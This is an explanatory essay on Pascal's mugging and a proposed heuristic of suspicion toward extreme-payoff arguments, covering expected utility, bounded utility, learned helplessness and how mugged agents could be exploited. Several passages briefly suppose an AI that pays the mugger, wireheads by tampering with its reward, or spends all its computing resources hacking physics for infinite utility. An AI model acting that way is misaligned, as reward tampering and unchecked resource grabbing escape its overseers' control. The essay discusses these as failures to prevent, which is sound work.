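# Suspicion of extreme-payoff arguments as a decision heuristic

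## What is an extreme-payoff argument?

An extreme-payoff argument is an argument for making a sacrifice because it has a tiny probability of bringing an enormous gain or averting an enormous loss. Philosophers mostly study such arguments through a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and, with no evidence, promises or threatens something so vast that the standard theory of rational choice favours paying. Most people find paying absurd, but it is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong. One suggestion is that an agent (a person, or anything else that makes choices) should treat this pattern of argument as a warning in itself and deliberate for longer before acting on an argument that fits it.

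### Expected utility

The theory that gives the mugger an opening is expected utility theory. It works with two kinds of number. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how confident the agent is that something will happen. A utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, given the act, and adds up the results:

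EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

According to the theory, a rational agent picks the act for which this sum is highest.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates the calculation with a small bet. Someone who values money at face value can pay a dollar to play a game that is equally likely to return nothing or three dollars. The game is worth 0 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so paying and playing is worth 0.5. Refusing is worth 0, so she should play. If the prize were two dollars, playing and refusing would tie, so the third dollar gives her a reason to play even though the probabilities are the same. An extreme-payoff argument also uses the size of the prize to justify a choice, but the prize is vastly larger.

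Utility need not be proportional to money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives Bernoulli's 1738 example, in which it can make sense for a rich man, but not for a pauper, to pay 9,000 ducats for a 50% chance at 20,000. The mugging would be easy to dismiss if it involved only money, because hardly anyone values a quadrillion dollars a million times as highly as a billion. The usual stories therefore involve lives, or days of happy life, where it is more tempting to say that twice as many is twice as good.

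There are two main defences of following the theory even when the probabilities are minute. The first appeals to the long run, since a person who plays the three-dollar game hundreds of times will almost certainly come out ahead. This gives little support to a bet with one chance in 10 quadrillion of winning, because nobody will ever take enough such bets for the average to show. The second defence doesn't depend on repetition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if she were maximising the expected utility of some utility function. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rival theories, gives the axioms. She can compare any two gambles, her preferences are transitive, for any middling option there is some gamble between a better and a worse one that she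 likes exactly as much, and mixing two gambles with the same third one never changes her ranking of them. So someone who wants to refuse the mugger on principle must either reject an axiom or dispute the utilities or probabilities used in the calculation.

### Two muggings

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if he doesn't get them, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. (The Matrix is the computer simulation in which, on this story, everybody lives.)

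The arrows are a notation that Donald Knuth introduced for very large whole numbers. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it:

- 3↑3 is ordinary exponentiation, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 3↑3, or 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. The known universe doesn't hold nearly enough atoms to write that number out in digits.

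The mugger's number has a fourth arrow.

Yudkowsky argues that a claim's probability need not shrink as fast as its payoff grows, which answers the natural objection that a claim this outlandish must be equally improbable. He uses Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that gives a hypothesis a prior probability of about 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Magic powers from outside the simulation take a long program to describe, so their probability is tiny. But the number of victims adds very little to K, because a short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3. If the mugger's whole story took a million bits, its probability would be about 1 in 10^301,030. A tower of only four threes has more than 3.6 trillion digits, so multiplying it by that probability would remove only about 301,030 of them, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger than that tower.

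One reader of the post objected that paying might just as well cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. This objection works only if they cancel exactly. If the victims are even slightly safer when the agent pays, perhaps because people keep their word a little more often than chance, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 is large enough to favor paying. Yudkowsky's own concern was that an AI built to use Solomonoff induction would act on this calculation, whereas a person would dismiss the mugger.

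Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, changed the threat to a promise and put a figure on every step. A mugger who has forgotten his gun stops Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and offers to pay him double the value of his wallet tomorrow if he hands it over now. Pascal refuses, and refuses again at ten times the value. Asked how likely the mugger is to keep a promise, Pascal says perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal has a good answer, which is that the promise becomes less likely to be kept as it grows. The wallet holds 10 livres, and a man who might conceivably bring back 100 livres is much less likely to bring back 20,000.

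The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can deliver any finite amount of utility. He asks Pascal for the probability that he both has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^−16). Pascal values the 10 livres at one happy day, or 1 Util. He also holds that 2,000 happy days are exactly twice as good as 1,000, and he sets no upper limit on utility. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days is therefore worth 10^16 × 10^−16 = 1 Util in expectation, the same as the 10 livres. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion. That is worth 100 Utils in expectation, 99 more than the wallet, so Pascal hands it over.

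### When the mugger wins

Both stories turn on one inequality. Let p be the probability that the speaker can and will deliver, V the payoff and c the price, all in the same units of utility. The agent pays when

p × V > c.

If the argument involves a threat, V is the loss averted and p is the amount by which paying lowers the probability of that loss. For Bostrom's Pascal, p is 10^−16 and c is 1 happy day, so the expected gain exceeds the cost if he is promised more than 10^16 happy days.

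One possible objection is that Pascal assigned a single probability to every promise in advance. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reports that the philosopher Peter Baumann called such a probability extremely implausible. The essay also argues that infinitely many possible payouts cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed 1. That is true of mutually exclusive payouts, but Pascal's probability is for the single claim that the mugger will keep whatever promise he makes, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Baumann's objection is better, because a larger promise is surely harder to believe.

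The mugger can still succeed if p falls as V grows, as long as it falls slowly enough for p × V to pass any limit. Suppose p shrinks with the square root of the payoff, so that p = 10^−16/√V. A promise of 10^16 days then has a probability of only 10^−24, and Pascal rightly turns it down. But p × V is 10^−16 × √V, which exceeds 1 once V exceeds 10^32, so the mugger can simply name a bigger number. If p instead falls in exact proportion to V, the product never changes, and an agent who refuses one offer will refuse them all at the same price. If p falls faster still, bigger promises are worth less than smaller ones. Only the first case leaves the agent vulnerable to a bigger promise. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes the same cases.

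*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes the general condition. It calls a theory of value reckless if, for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is some finite payoff y such that getting y with probability p is better than getting x for sure. Anyone who ranks gambles by expected value and puts no upper limit on value is reckless in this sense, because they can always choose a y worth more than 1/p times as much as x, which makes p times the value of y greater than the value of x.

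Rejecting recklessness also has implausible consequences. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so refusing looks foolish. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working. Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first must either reject some swap, however large the gain, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Pascal's mugging has been hard to resolve because the recklessness that leads Pascal to hand over his wallet follows from a series of judgments that each look sensible.

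An agent can run into this trouble even without a mugger. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) proved that, under a prior of Solomonoff's kind, a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The proof constructs a sequence of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink, so the sum never settles on a value. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) reached a similar result for an agent choosing between policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation. If the agent's utility function is unbounded, computable and dependent only on what the agent perceives, the agent cannot use expected utility to choose a policy. On these assumptions the mugger hardly matters, because the hypotheses the agent has to add up already include possibilities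 as extravagant as his threat.

### The mugging and Pascal's Wager

The name alludes to Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, and the two are easily confused. In the Wager, the reward for belief is infinite. If p is the probability that God exists and f is the finite value of believing if God does not exist, then the expected value of believing is ∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞ for any p that is positive and not infinitesimal, while the expected value of not believing is finite.

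Critics of the Wager can object to its infinite payoff. Standard expected utility theory gives every outcome a real number as its utility, so an infinitely good outcome falls outside the theory and violates its continuity axiom. Rival gods are another problem, because belief in any one of them would have the same infinite value. Some defenders respond by choosing the most probable god, and recent mathematics offers a more principled way to do this. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) uses the hyperreals, a number system that contains infinite numbers of different sizes. If heaven is worth kω, where ω is one of these infinite numbers, and p is the probability of receiving it, then the Wager is worth pkω, which depends on p.

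None of these moves helps against the mugger, because the mugging involves only finite quantities, which the theory already allows. In Bostrom's dialogue, when Pascal admits doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite".

### Three repairs, and a rule about reasoning

Most responses alter something in the inequality p × V > c, so that the mugger cannot win merely by naming a larger number.

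**Bounded utility** puts a ceiling, M, on the utility of any outcome. A promise with probability p of being kept is then worth at most p × M, so an agent asked to pay c refuses whenever p is below c/M. If the ceiling is 20 billion and the price is 20, she pays only if she thinks the chance of delivery is better than one in a billion.

**A probability cutoff** treats every probability below some threshold as zero. With a threshold of one in a trillion, Bostrom's Pascal would multiply the promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days by zero and keep his wallet. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a similar rule in a 1714 letter. Critics object that any particular threshold looks arbitrary.

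A prior that falls as the payoff grows makes larger promises less credible from the start. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes one version, the leverage penalty, in which the chance that someone has the power to affect 10^n people is roughly 1 in 10^n. If the mugger adds a zero to the promised payoff V, the odds against him also gain a zero, so the expected payoff stays the same. The economist Robin Hanson suggested the underlying idea, that a random person's claims about their power are a poor guide to whether huge numbers of people will come to harm.

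All of these repairs change what the agent values or believes. The suspicion heuristic is instead a rule about how to reason before acting. *No, I won't go there, it feels like you're trying to Pascal-mug* (Rupert, 2018) proposes that when an argument has the extreme-payoff pattern, the agent should spend more computing time before she acts on it. Because this rule leaves her values and beliefs unchanged, she can follow it with an unbounded utility function and no cutoff, or combine it with any of the repairs, but it cannot by itself settle whether to pay. Bostrom's Pascal could think for a week and still be weighing 100 Utils against 1, unless that thinking gave him a reason to change one of his numbers.

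## What does the heuristic tell an agent to do?

The suspicion heuristic comes from a short blog post, *No, I won't go there* (Rupert, 2018). Rupert wrote it during a summer fellows programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to build safe AI. As Pace (2019) records in *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018*, the programme gave participants a day to write up ideas they had been thinking about. Rupert explores the feeling that an agent who ends up paying Pascal's mugger is being unreasonable, and hedges most steps with "plausibly" or "perhaps". The resulting rule is a sketch, and an agent would have to fill in a good deal to follow it.

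### "Very Goodhartable"

Rupert starts with a conversation at a MIRI workshop. One person mentioned that the philosopher Amanda Askell takes Pascal's Wager seriously. The argument is that a possible outcome with infinite utility deserves attention if its probability isn't infinitesimal. The other person replied, "Oh, but that's very Goodhartable."

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exam results may be a fair guide to how much pupils have learned until someone pays schools by those results and the schools start teaching to the exam. Expected utility is also a measure, of how good an act is, and anyone who knows that an agent acts on it has a reason to push it up. Bostrom's mugger does this openly. He raises the expected payoff by promising more, though nothing else about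 him has changed.

The workshop remark was about the Wager, where the payoff is already infinite and nobody can make it bigger. But a speaker can still promise an infinite reward for any conduct he likes, so the complaint applies to the Wager too.

According to Rupert, the worry is that reasoning in this way would open an agent up to exploitation by others who don't share its core values. The post then makes one claim about psychology and another about what an agent ought to do. The psychological claim is that this danger is the main reason people find paying unreasonable, though Rupert also guesses that natural selection may have contributed to the feeling. That claim could be true even if the feeling is a poor guide to action.

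### Trigger, response and exit

An agent that regularly gave in to mugging-style reasoning would be exploitable. Roughly, the heuristic is that an agent that can see this weakness in an argument for some action should, in Rupert's words, "invest more computing time before actually taking the action".

To follow a rule like this, an agent needs to know when the rule applies (the trigger), what to do then (the response), and when to stop (the exit).

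For Rupert, the heuristic applies when other people could use an argument against the agent. A small probability combined with a large payoff isn't enough to trigger it, since an ordinary fire insurance policy has both. One way to test for this is to ask whether a speaker with no power to deliver anything could have made the same case, and whether he could have strengthened it by naming a bigger number. Bostrom's mugger could have done both, but a fire insurer can't, because the homeowner can look up how often houses burn down and the insurer can't change that figure by talking. Although the agent faces a single decision, she asks what would happen to someone who was regularly persuaded by arguments like this one, and applies the answer to the argument she has just heard.

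Rupert's examples imply a broader trigger than the heuristic's wording does. Rupert hopes that an AI with a similar heuristic would avoid large-scale wireheading, which means getting a reward by tampering with whatever produces it, and wouldn't put all its computing resources into finding a way to hack the laws of physics and produce infinite utility. The physics example has no mugger. The AI has come up with the argument by itself, and no one else need gain if the AI acts on it. An agent that looked only for possible exploiters would miss this case. To catch it, the agent would have to be suspicious of any argument whose payoff can grow without limit while nothing in the world checks it.

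The response is easier to state. The agent spends more time thinking, and meanwhile does not act.

The post doesn't provide an exit. It never specifies how much extra time is enough, or what the agent should do if the time runs out and the argument still looks good. There are hints, but they point in different directions:

- The title, with its "No, I won't go there", sounds like a refusal. On this reading the agent thinks for a while and then keeps her money, whatever the sum comes to.
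- The rule speaks of investing time "before actually taking the action", which suggests that she goes ahead if nothing turns up. Bostrom's Pascal would then hand over his wallet a little later in the evening.
- Rupert also describes people who feel suspicious before they have "constructed the decision-theoretic argument" for not paying. That makes suspicion a stopgap until the argument arrives, and assumes that there is such an argument to be found.

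These are three different rules. If the agent refuses when the time is up, her suspicion decides the outcome and the deliberation is a formality. If she pays, a mugger can get the money just by waiting. If she waits for a decisive argument, she may wait forever. This last rule is especially awkward for Rupert, because an agent who keeps computing for as long as the stakes seem to justify it could use up all her resources on the mugger's offer. That is close to the behaviour in the physics example that the heuristic was supposed to prevent. Without a stopping rule, the heuristic specifies only what the agent should do next.

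### Does it matter whether anyone is out there?

Rupert wants the vulnerability to count "independently of whether such exploitation is in fact likely to occur". This is a strong condition, and it looks like a mistake in terms of expected utility.

Suppose q is the probability that the argument comes from someone trying to exploit the agent, r is the probability that more thought would expose him if so, c is what she would lose by paying, and d is the cost of the delay. As protection against exploitation, the delay is worth it when

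q × r × c > d.

If q is 1/2, r is 1/5 and the mugger wants $100, she should be willing to give up $10 worth of her time. If q is one in a million, the delay is worth only 1/500 of a cent. A castaway who will never meet another person has a q of zero and nothing to protect, but under Rupert's rule she should still stop and think.

The condition still has some merit, because the agent has to estimate q with the same judgement that the speaker is trying to influence. A mugger who can persuade her to take his magic powers seriously can probably also persuade her that he is honest, so a rule that applied only when q seemed high would fail against the most persuasive muggers. If she responds to the form of the argument instead, she doesn't have to trust an estimate that he may already have distorted.

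The condition is also easier to defend because the response is mild. An agent that ignores q and thinks for ten minutes usually loses only ten minutes, whereas one that ignored q and refused every suspicious offer would lose the good ones too. The condition gets harder to defend as the delay grows, which is another reason to want an exit.

Rupert models the condition on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. The guarantee covers even traders that nobody will ever build. Whether that standard also applies to actions, not just beliefs, is a separate question.

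### Four ways to keep the wallet

Suppose Bostrom's Pascal gets home that night with his wallet. Several quite different things might have happened in the alley.

Pascal may have refused the mugger, but that leaves open why. Perhaps he puts a ceiling on utility, so that the promised reward was never worth the price. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, Hiller and Hasan offer another reason, which they consider consistent with classical decision theory. They adapt the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager into a "many muggers" reply: when an offer makes a tiny chance of a great reward stand out, the agent may discount that chance provided that there are many others symmetric with it. Or Pascal may have had no reason and acted against his own calculation.

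Pascal may instead have lowered the probability he assigns to the payoff, then calculated as before. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* takes this approach. It traces part of the problem to an epistemological flaw in the agent and proposes a prior that limits how much anyone can take from the agent. With this prior, Pascal can turn down both this mugger and the next one immediately.

In "Pascal's Mugging", a mugger promises Pascal a vast number of extra happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal follows the suspicion heuristic, he delays his decision. He still gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping the promise and still values the promised days in full, so his wallet is safe only while he is thinking. If the mugger gives him ten seconds and his rule requires a minute, delaying has the same result as refusing, and he will miss any genuine offer that expires that quickly.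 A mugger who knows the rule will leave the offer open until Pascal has finished thinking.

Finally, Pascal may have refused to act on an argument he felt unable to assess. On this reading, he might agree that he can't find the flaw and still do what he would have done if the mugger had never spoken. He doesn't ask for more time, because he distrusts his own thinking about such arguments.

If the mugger comes back the next night and floats six feet off the ground, Pascal's response depends on how he handled the first offer. If he has a flat policy of refusal, he ignores the floating. If he had lowered the probability of the mugger's claim, he can now raise it in the ordinary way. If he was still deliberating, he has new evidence to consider. If he refused because he distrusts clever arguments, he can also respond, because the floating is something he observed rather than another argument.

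### Epistemic learned helplessness

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, defends the last of these attitudes. In psychology, learned helplessness is when an animal or a person stops trying to escape something bad after many failed attempts. Alexander applies the idea to judging arguments. A friend complained to him that most people lack the basic skill of believing a conclusion when given a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that the skill would be a terrible thing for most people to have.

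He had learned this from pseudohistory. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos* and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so devastating that he couldn't believe he had fallen for the book, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which won him back. This went on for several more rounds, until he read other crackpots. Each had a seemingly unanswerable case that Noah's Flood was a memory of something different, such as the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or tsunamis from a meteor strike. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

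Alexander gives the attitude a Bayesian defence in a single sentence: if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way, and he should keep his prior. Bayes' theorem shows how this works:

P(true, given convincing) = P(convincing, given true) × P(true) / P(convincing)

If 100 of 10,000 surprising claims are true, and 90% of both the true and the false claims come with a convincing argument, a listener will hear convincing arguments for 90 true claims and 8,910 false ones. Of those 9,000 claims, 1% are true, the same share as in the original 10,000, so hearing a convincing argument gives him no reason to think a claim is more likely to be true.

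Suppose instead that only 30% of the false claims come with a convincing argument. Convincing arguments then support 2,970 false claims and, as before, 90 true ones, so the share that are true rises to 90/3,060, or about 3%. A convincing argument is now evidence for a claim, but the claim is still very probably false. The odds would reach even only if fewer than 1% of false claims had convincing arguments.

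The defence doesn't require the two rates to be exactly equal. If at least 90% of false claims come with convincing arguments, then even if every true claim does too, a convincing argument can raise a prior of 1% only to about 1.1%. The rival crackpots were strong evidence that false claims often come with convincing arguments, because at most one of their accounts of the Flood could be true and all of them had convinced him.

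Delaying can be the better policy if more thought weeds out false arguments faster than true ones. With the same figures, if a week of checking left 90% of the true claims standing and only 3% of the false ones, a claim that survived would have about a 23% chance of being true. Alexander argues that in some fields he could check for a week and still be fooled as often as before. A puzzled agent would therefore do opposite things under the suspicion heuristic and under learned helplessness, and which she should follow depends on how good she is at finding the mistakes.

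One problem with using learned helplessness against the mugger is that the attitude Alexander describes is stronger than his defence of it. He would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the clever arguer is right, but the calculation only supports staying at 1%. The difference hardly matters for historical claims, but it matters enormously for extreme-payoff arguments, because they can succeed with only a small probability.

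The second problem is that the mugger doesn't try to change Pascal's probability. Pascal named 1 in 10 quadrillion himself and lost his wallet without raising it. Learned helplessness can save him only if he applies it to a different step, the inference from "the expected payoff is greater than the price" to "so I should pay". He might reasonably doubt his ability to judge that step. Alexander lists Pascal's mugging among the ideas he has never heard a coherent argument against and never seen anyone fully live by. But the step is a claim about how to choose, and nobody has a record of how often convincing claims of that sort turn out to be true, so the figures that work for pseudohistory have no obvious counterpart here.

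### Who should take ideas seriously?

An agent who ignores convincing arguments will also ignore sound ones. Alexander acknowledges this, noting that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" is the belief that sounds weird. In *Can arguments change minds?*, Dutilh Novaes discusses John Stuart Mill's classic statement of the opposing view. Mill held that people correct their errors by encountering arguments against them, and that even true beliefs decay into "dead dogma" when nobody challenges them.

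Dutilh Novaes thinks Mill was too optimistic about how people behave. In her model, before anyone weighs an argument's content, the argument has to reach them, and they have to decide, largely on grounds of trust, that its source is worth engaging with. Alexander makes this kind of decision when he sides with the archaeologists. It's a sensible way for a person to save time, but Dutilh Novaes points out that it also means people in marginalised groups get less of a hearing, however good their arguments are.

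She also reports that group discussion clearly helps with problems that have a single right answer in an agreed framework, such as a problem in mathematics, but that there is no conclusive evidence of a similar benefit for questions of value and judgement. Pascal's mugging involves both. A friend can check that 10^18 × 10^−16 is 100, but whether Pascal should hand over his wallet because of that result is a matter of judgement, and discussing it may not help him decide.

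Alexander answers the objection by saying that whether to take ideas seriously depends on who is reasoning and about what. He thinks it is a mistake for 99% of people 99% of the time, and that people should at least learn to tell good ideas from bad ones first. Someone who can't would be at the mercy of any politician, crooked businessman or smooth-talking partner, which is an everyday version of Rupert's worry about exploitation. The cleverest people Alexander knows do tend to take ideas seriously, but he suspects this is because they can do it without immediate disaster. He trusts his own reasoning on most matters and limits his helplessness to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

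He is still glad that some people never acquire the attitude. He writes that they are more likely to become terrorists, Velikovskians or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong and spread the idea widely enough for everyone else to consider it. Medicine has a procedure for deciding which new claims to take seriously. Doctors ignore most exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, until further studies and meta-analyses have tested them and institutions have sifted the results. Evidence can therefore end a doctor's suspicion, which Rupert's rule does not allow. But this works only for claims that can be tested, and no trial can establish whether a stranger has powers from outside the Matrix.

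Under this division of labour, each person also has to work out which side they belong on. Alexander found out which side he was on by reading several crackpots who contradicted one another. An agent facing the mugger could do something similar by imagining a second stranger who promises just as many happy days if she keeps her wallet. If she finds his case as good as the mugger's, her sense of being persuaded is a poor guide to offers this large.

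## How could others exploit an agent that such arguments persuade?

If an agent acts on extreme-payoff arguments, other people can choose what she does. Someone who wants her to do a thing attaches a large enough promise to it, and she does it. This is the worry behind the suspicion heuristic, and it has several steps:

1. The agent does whatever has the highest expected utility.
2. For any act, however unwelcome, there is some promise so large that she should do the act even though the promise is almost certainly empty.
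3. Making a promise larger costs the speaker nothing.
4. Some people want her to do things that are bad for her, and they can reach her.
5. So those people can get her to do them.

An agent who acts whenever p × V > c will accept a loss of c once the payoff V, promised with probability p, is worth more than c/p. Bostrom's Pascal, whose p is 10^−16, will hand over a wallet worth one happy day for a promise of more than 10^16 happy days. He will work unpaid for a year, losing 365 happy days, for a promise of more than 3.65 × 10^18. If he has 15,000 happy days left, he will give up all of them for a little over 1.5 × 10^20, so the mugger can get Pascal's life instead of his wallet by adding four digits to the promise.

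If Pascal's confidence in the mugger's promise falls with the square root of the amount promised, the mugger must add two zeros to that amount for each tenfold increase in what he demands. He can do this easily, since he only has to name a larger number.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* suggests that the mugger might ask for something other than money. He might ask the agent to help spread his new cult, to spend the rest of her life searching the Bible statistically for messages from God, or to help bomb some buildings. The bombing would mostly harm people who never heard the argument. A mugger can also use a threat to keep the agent from doing something she wants to do.

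People who want incompatible things from such an agent can outbid each other with promises. Suppose one stranger promises 10^20 happy days if the agent stays at home, and another promises 10^21 if she goes out. If she finds them equally credible, she goes out, unless the first stranger raises his offer. Both can keep raising their offers just by naming larger numbers, so her own reasons for staying in or going out soon stop mattering. A commenter under Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* predicted that, once people learned about such an agent, "the world will no longer contain acceptable outcomes" for it.

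The claim that a large enough promise always exists is the argument's most disputable step. An agent with bounded utility or a leverage penalty can deny it, so the argument applies to agents who are reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

### What happens when the mugger comes back?

In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, a mugger offers the agent a one in a quadrillion chance at 100 quadrillion units of value, for a price of 20. The offer is worth 100 to her in expectation, so she counts each deal as a gain of 80. The essay points out that the mugger can repeat the deal until she is broke.

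If she has $10,000 and each deal costs her $20, she has nothing left after 500 deals, although by her own calculations she is ahead by 40,000. The probability that the mugger has kept even one of his 500 promises is at most 500 in a quadrillion, or one in 2 trillion.

Growing poorer doesn't protect her. Her last $20 may have to buy food, which could make it a thousand times as valuable to her as the first $20, but the mugger can offset that by adding three zeros to the payoff he promises. For the same reason, he doesn't need to come back, because he could ask for the whole $10,000 on the first night, along with anything she could borrow or steal. Repetition matters more when the mugger is cautious, or when there are many muggers and each wants a little.

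Failed promises teach her little about the man, because she already expected them to fail. A failure does rule out the idea that he always pays the next day, but he can then say that the reward comes after the hundredth payment, and she has to give that some probability too. Even if each failure makes her ten times less confident, he can make up for it by promising ten times as much next time. In Yudkowsky's version she doesn't see the failures, because the people she is paying to save are outside the Matrix.

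If an agent's confidence falls faster than the promise grows, a mugger might try to exploit her with many small promises instead of one large one. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines a mugger who asks for a penny instead of $20, and mentions that he will ask another 1,999 times. Suppose the agent gives him a 2% chance of paying a promised dollar, and her confidence falls with the square of the promise. She would refuse to pay $20 for a promised $2,000, which is worth only a thousandth of a cent to her. But she would pay a penny for a promised dollar, which she values at 2 cents, and 2,000 pennies also come to $20. She can defend herself by keeping track of whether he pays. A man with a 2% chance of paying should pay about 40 times in 2,000, so she will notice long before the end that he never does. She can't learn this way when the chance is one in a quadrillion, because an honest mugger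 and a fraud would produce the same record for as long as she lives.

### Is the mugging a Dutch book?

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* says of the mugging that "we seem to have a money pump or a Dutch Book", but it doesn't meet the strict definition of either.

A money pump is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her worse off than if she had made none. The agent in the usual example has circular preferences. She prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and she will pay a cent for any swap she likes. Starting with tea, she pays to swap it for cocoa, then for coffee, then for tea again. She now has the tea she started with and three cents less, and she would have been worse off whatever the state of the world.

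A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee the agent a loss. An agent who pays the mugger loses in almost every case, but if the mugger is telling the truth, the agent ends up better off than anyone who has ever lived.

Repeating the mugger's offer doesn't turn it into a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses in every case. Such a set must have a negative total expected value. But each of the mugger's offers has a positive expected value for the agent, and any finite number of positive values has a positive sum. So however many times she pays, there must be at least one case in which she comes out ahead.

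This proof breaks down when there are infinitely many offers, and then unbounded utility really can lead to a Dutch book. Imagine a coin that someone tosses until it lands heads, and a series of offers with stakes in units of utility:

- Offer 1: lose 1 if the first head comes on toss 1, gain 3 if it comes on toss 2.
- Offer 2: lose 4 if it comes on toss 2, gain 9 if it comes on toss 3.
- Offer 3: lose 10 if it comes on toss 3, gain 21 if it comes on toss 4.

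The series goes on in the same way. Each gain is one more than twice the loss in the same offer, and each new loss is one more than the previous gain. All the offers look good. The first is worth −1 × 1/2 + 3 × 1/4 = 1/4, and the second is worth −4 × 1/4 + 9 × 1/8 = 1/8. But an agent who accepts all of them loses exactly 1, whichever toss brings the first head. If it comes on toss 3, for example, she gains 9 from the second offer and loses 10 from the third. (The coin could in principle never land heads, but that has probability zero.)

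The trick needs stakes that grow without limit, so it is a real problem for an agent with unbounded utility but can't be used against one whose utility has an upper bound. Pascal's mugging is a different case, because Pascal hears only one offer and could never hear infinitely many.

The mugging also differs from a Dutch book in what the exploiter has to know. A bookmaker who makes a Dutch book needs to know which bets the agent will accept, but he doesn't need to know more than she does about how the bets will turn out. The mugger profits because he knows he won't pay, like someone selling a lottery ticket he knows to be void.

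Anyone can lose money to a better-informed liar, but this agent can lose it to a liar who hasn't convinced her. Suppose a swindler offers her a fake watch for $500, and it would be worth $1,000 to her if genuine and nothing otherwise. He has to get her to think it more likely than not to be genuine, and a careful buyer can make that difficult. The mugger can leave her confidence at one in a quadrillion and raise the promised payoff until paying him has the higher expected value.

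The mugged agent is still exploitable in a looser sense, that is, others can predictably get her to act for their ends at her own expense. This is because the person who gains from her choice also names the payoff that decides it. A near-certain loss alone wouldn't make her exploitable, since most people who insure a house against fire also pay for years and get nothing back.

This looser charge of exploitability is weaker than a Dutch book, which would show that her choices defeat her own aims whatever the world is like. She can still reply that every payment raised her expected utility, and whether that reply succeeds depends on how her losses compare with the promised payoff.

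### Would anyone bother?

The argument also assumes that exploiters exist and can find her, which is easy to doubt. Strangers don't go around claiming to control the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, so someone who would pay such a stranger might never meet one. Nobody can tell by looking at her that she would pay. Even if she published an essay saying so, she could still lose nothing, because few readers would want to cheat her and hardly any could reach her for less than the five dollars they would make.

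Fraud by email is a useful comparison, because it involves strangers who promise large sums to people they know nothing about. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out when such attempts pay. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, divides a population into people who will yield a profit if someone attacks them and people who will yield nothing. Let d be the share who will yield a profit, G the net gain from each of them and C the cost of an attempt. Attacking everybody is profitable when

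d > C / (G + C).

For example, if 1% of people are viable targets, the net gain from a success must exceed 99 times the cost of an attempt.

G is the mugger's gain after subtracting C, the cost of the attempt, so G + C is the amount the victim hands over. The mugger therefore profits if the share of people who pay, multiplied by the price, is greater than the cost of asking each person. If one person in 10,000 would pay $5, asking must cost less than a twentieth of a cent per person for the mugger to profit.

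Approaching people in the street would not be worth a mugger's time if only one in 10,000 paid him five dollars. If he spoke to one person a minute, he would need about 167 hours to make that five dollars. If he values his time at $7.25 an hour, each conversation costs him about 12 cents.

*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010), a set of lecture slides, distinguishes attacks mainly by whether twice as many cost twice as much. They do if each one takes personal effort, but not if a computer sends the messages. The slides use the example of a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If the campaign just broke even, each email cost 0.0008 cents. For the same $2,800, someone who spent an hour on each target at the minimum wage would reach 386 people.

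These costs give the share of people who must pay before the mugger breaks even:

| Method | Cost per attempt | If each payer gives $5 | If each payer gives $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of personal effort | $7.25 | Never pays | 1 in 6,900 |
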